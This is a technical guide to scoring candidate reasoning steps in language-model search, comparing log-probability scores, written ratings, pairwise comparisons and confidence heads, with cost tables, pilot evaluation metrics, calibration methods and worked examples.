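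Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability settings as ignored, so a program written for OpenAI's service can request log probabilities from Claude and get a reply without them and no error. Claude's native interface has its own documentation, which is also worth checking.

Even where a service supports token probabilities, some requests for them can fail, so it is worth testing the exact request you plan to use before building on it. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested several models with reasoning off and found that GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 returned a server error when asked for more than one. Another developer, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got an empty list whenever the request also enforced a fixed output format.

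### Match the score to the decision

| Decision | With token probabilities | With text only |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking siblings (alternative next steps from one parent) | Expected rating or log odds of "Yes" | Ratings of all siblings in one request |
| Stopping or abstaining | Verdict probability, mapped to observed accuracy | Separate written rating, mapped the same way |
| Comparing or combining scores across depths | Probability of "Yes" when asked whether the solution will succeed, mapped at each depth | Written chance of success, mapped at each depth |

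Candidate likelihood is a useful baseline for all of these and takes no extra computation. For deciding whether a model should give its own answer, Kim and Kang recommend using the answer's likelihood under the prompt that produced it. A threshold set this way doesn't carry over to answers from another source.

The options differ greatly in cost. In this example, the instructions, the problem and the earlier steps take 800 tokens in total, each of five siblings takes 50, and each written rating or choice takes 5. OpenAI lists *GPT-6 Astra* at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The last column includes 500 tokens of reasoning before each reply.

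| Way to score five siblings | Calls | Input tokens | Reply tokens | Cost with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood saved during generation | 0 | 0 | 0 | not available |
| Verdict probability or expected rating | 5 | 4,250 | 5 | not available |
| One written rating each | 5 | 4,250 | 25 | $0.17 |
| Sixteen written ratings each | 80 | 68,000 | 400 | $2.70 |
| All five rated in one request | 1 | 1,050 | 25 | $0.04 |
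| Every pair compared in both orders | 20 | 18,000 | 100 | $0.69 |

An eight-step search that keeps five partial solutions has 36 such groups to score. Scoring them costs about $1.30 per problem with joint ratings and $97 with sixteen ratings per candidate.

### Run a pilot on the search's own candidates

To check a scorer, one can run the search on about 60 problems with known answers and save every candidate, including those the search drops. Taking one group of five siblings from each problem, at varying depths, gives 300 candidates. Answers from a standard benchmark are a poor substitute, because a search keeps producing new candidates and favors those that the scorer overrates.

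The labels have to match the decision. If the score is meant to measure whether the solution is correct so far, a person or a program can check each step. If it is meant to measure prospects, the same model can complete each partial solution 20 times. Two siblings are worth comparing only if their success rates differ by at least 0.3, about twice the standard error of the difference. For AUROC and ECE, each completion can count as one outcome, right or wrong.

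Then calculate the following for each scorer:

- the share of replies that a program can read
- the number of distinct values and the share of sibling pairs that tie
- pairwise accuracy among siblings, counting a tie as half correct
- AUROC and ECE over all the candidates
- repeatability, by scoring 50 candidates five times each
- the change in ranking under a second prompt with the same meaning

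Pairwise accuracy among siblings matters most for a search, and it can be poor even when AUROC is high. Suppose half the problems are easy, with 90% of candidates correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A scorer that gives 0.9 to every candidate on an easy problem and 0.3 to every candidate on a hard one has an AUROC of 0.90. But all siblings tie, so its pairwise accuracy is 50%, which is chance level.

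A pilot of this size detects only large differences. With 150 right and 150 wrong candidates, an AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.06, or wider if candidates for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Alves and Vermeersch had 164 answers from TruthfulQA, on which a judge model had an AUROC of 0.66 and their trained classifier 0.62. The intervals overlapped too much to tell which was better.

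Small samples also inflate ECE. With 300 candidates spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated scorer would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance, so a value that low is not worth trying to correct.

To compare two scorers, Kim and Kang used a paired bootstrap. They drew 10,000 random samples, with replacement, from the same answers and recalculated both scores on each sample to get an interval for the difference. In a search pilot, the program should draw whole problems instead of single candidates, because candidates for the same problem share its difficulty.

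A threshold should be tested on answers that weren't used to choose it. Alves and Vermeersch set a threshold for one of their text-based classifiers so that 97% of accepted answers would be correct. When they applied it to held-out answers, only 94.2% of those accepted were correct, so the error rate was nearly twice the intended 3%.

### Decide what to change

The limits in this table are rough judgments and depend on how costly mistakes are.

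| Pilot result | What to try |
|---|---|
| More than 2% of replies are unreadable | Simplify the format and ask again instead of assigning a default score |
| More than 20% of sibling pairs tie | Use an expected rating, a joint rating or pairwise comparison |
| AUROC is good, but sibling accuracy is near 50% | Use the score for abstaining only, and find another one for ranking |
| AUROC is below 0.6 | Change the question or the kind of score, or add an external check |
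| AUROC is good, but ECE is above 0.10 | Rescale the scores |
| Repeated scores vary more than siblings differ | Average them, or read token probabilities |
| A new wording changes many of the top-ranked siblings | Average over several wordings, and keep more candidates at each step |

The first problem can be specific to one model. When Kim and Kang asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, Llama-3-8B left out the required label so often that only 26% of its replies were usable. For the other four models, at least 99% were usable.

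Token scores can fail the repeatability check too. Programs often process several texts together and pad the shorter ones to match the longest. Kim and Kang found that this padding changed the scores of Qwen3.5-9B, so they scored its answers one at a time.

### Rescale the scores

For temperature scaling, choose the temperature $T$ on labeled candidates, usually as the value that gives the observed labels the highest probability. If the logit of "Yes" is $z$ higher than that of "No", the rescaled verdict probability is

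$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

A difference of 4.0 gives a probability of 0.98. Dividing the difference by a temperature of 2.5 reduces it to 1.6 and the probability to 0.83. Temperature scaling keeps all candidates in the same order, so it can't improve sibling accuracy or AUROC.

Rescaling can change which path ranks first when a search multiplies step scores, though. Suppose path A has two steps with logit differences of 2.5 each, and path B has steps with 6.0 and 1.5. Converting these to probabilities and multiplying them gives 0.85 for A and 0.82 for B. Dividing the logit differences by a temperature of 2.5 first changes the products to 0.53 and 0.59, which puts B ahead. A search that multiplies scores should rescale each step's score before multiplying.

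Platt scaling is the better choice for a model that is overconfident on problems it mostly gets wrong. Isotonic regression maps many different scores to the same value, so it's best to rank siblings by the original scores and use the mapped scores only for thresholds.

A single mapping may not suit both easy and hard candidates. Kumar and colleagues split their image tasks into three difficulty levels and calculated the error margins separately for each. The resulting intervals were narrower on easy tasks and contained the human score more often on hard tasks. A search could similarly fit separate mappings for early and late steps, but each mapping would need its own labeled candidates.

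### Average repeated ratings

If one rating has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average of 16 independent ratings has a standard error of $1.2/\sqrt{16} = 0.3$, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.42. If one sibling deserves half a point more than another, a single rating of each puts them in the wrong order about 38% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. Averaging 16 ratings of each reduces this to 12%.

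Averaging can't remove an error that all the ratings share. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* gives an example from a version of Qwen3-8B trained with rewards for calibrated confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of math problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Averaging more samples would only measure that excessive confidence more precisely. The model also gave few distinct confidence values when it answered the same question repeatedly, so there would have been little variation to average out.

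Some services make repeated sampling easier than others. OpenAI's chat interface can return up to 128 replies to one request, where the model supports it, and charges for every reply's tokens. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns only one reply per request. Google's *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, a Japanese guide to configuring Gemini, lists temperature and the number of replies among the settings that the newest general-purpose models no longer support. With those models, each additional rating takes another call, and the developer can't use temperature to control how much the ratings vary.

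### Compare candidates directly

In a pairwise comparison, the model names the better of two candidates, so it doesn't matter how it uses a rating scale. Comparing every pair takes 10 calls for five candidates and 45 for ten. A knockout contest needs only four comparisons to find the best of five, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate.

Models often favor a candidate because of its position, so each pair needs a comparison in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, the pair should count as a tie. Longer candidates may also have an unfair advantage, which reversing the order does not fix. In the pilot, this bias can appear as the longer candidate in a pair winning much more often than the labels justify.

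Joint ratings take less compute than separate ratings, and they worked better in Tang and colleagues' computer tasks. They can also depend on the order of the candidates, so it helps to shuffle the candidates and ask twice. Neither method gives a score that a program can safely compare between parents or check against a stopping threshold.

### Train a confidence head

A confidence head is a probe used to score candidates. Alves and Vermeersch trained one with only 2,305 parameters. It adds little computation, but they fitted it on 74,873 graded answers. The 300 labels from a pilot are far too few for a head of this kind. Problems with known answers can supply more labels automatically.

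The head also did worse on new kinds of questions. On six question sets that Alves and Vermeersch had not used for training, its average AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.82, still above the 0.73 for token likelihood. The share of answers it could accept with 95% accuracy fell from 62% to 21%, even after they chose a new threshold using the new answers' labels. The drop was partly because the model got only 65% of the new questions right, compared with 81% of the earlier ones. No other method they tested could accept more than 0.4% of the new answers at that accuracy.

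Their text-based classifiers also work with text-only models. The AUROC of these classifiers fell from 0.80 to 0.73 on the new sets. All of these tests used finished answers, so a head that scores reasoning steps would need its own labels and test.

Kumar and colleagues' predictor needs fewer labels. They fitted it on about 2,860 answers, using only the log-probabilities of the five possible ratings. Adding measures of how concentrated the probabilities were did not improve it, so the five log-probabilities are a reasonable starting point.

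### Add an external check

Rescaling and averaging use only what the model already provides, but running a program or checking a proof can reveal an error that the model would repeat in every rating. A calculator shows that 952 − 55 = 887 is wrong, however confident the model is. In the Game of 24, a short program can try every way of combining the remaining numbers and determine without error whether 24 can still be reached.

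Most checks cover only part of what matters. A program can run and still solve the wrong problem. A proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the previous ones, but not that the steps lead toward the goal or that the formal statement matches the original problem. It therefore makes sense to drop candidates that fail a reliable check and then rank the rest by the model's scores.

### A small open model

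For example, an open model with 8 billion parameters might solve math problems in eight steps, with several versions of each step. All the scores are available, so the pilot compares saved likelihoods, verdict probabilities without reasoning, and expected ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. If their sibling accuracies on 200 pairs were 57%, 66% and 68%, the two-point difference between the last two could easily be chance. Verdict probability would be the more convenient choice of the two because, after Platt scaling on finished solutions, the same kind of score can also be used to decide when to stop.

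Next, a program checks the arithmetic in each step, which raises sibling accuracy to 76%. This is still too low for a search that keeps one candidate at a time, because even with only two versions of each step, the search would keep the right path in about 11% of runs. It is better to generate complete solutions, drop those with arithmetic errors and take a majority vote, using the verdict probability to break ties. A guided search is worth using only if it beats this method with the same number of tokens.

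### A text-only model

With GPT-6 Astra, the pilot can compare separate ratings with joint ratings of the same siblings. Suppose the separate ratings tie on 41% of pairs and have a sibling accuracy of 64%, while the joint ratings tie on 9% and reach 73%. The search should then use joint ratings and request them twice, with the candidates in a different order each time. If the two replies disagree about the best candidate, the search should keep both candidates. At the token counts assumed earlier, rating 36 groups this way costs about $2.65 per problem.

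To decide when to stop, the program needs a separate rating of each finished solution. It should put the solution in the user's message to reduce the model's bias toward its own replies. Suppose 120 finished solutions in the pilot are rated 95 or higher, and 96 of them (80%) are correct. If the task requires 90% and solutions with higher ratings are correct no more often, no threshold on this score will meet the requirement. The program can instead stop only when several finished solutions agree, provided that a new pilot shows this reaches 90%, and send the remaining problems to a person.
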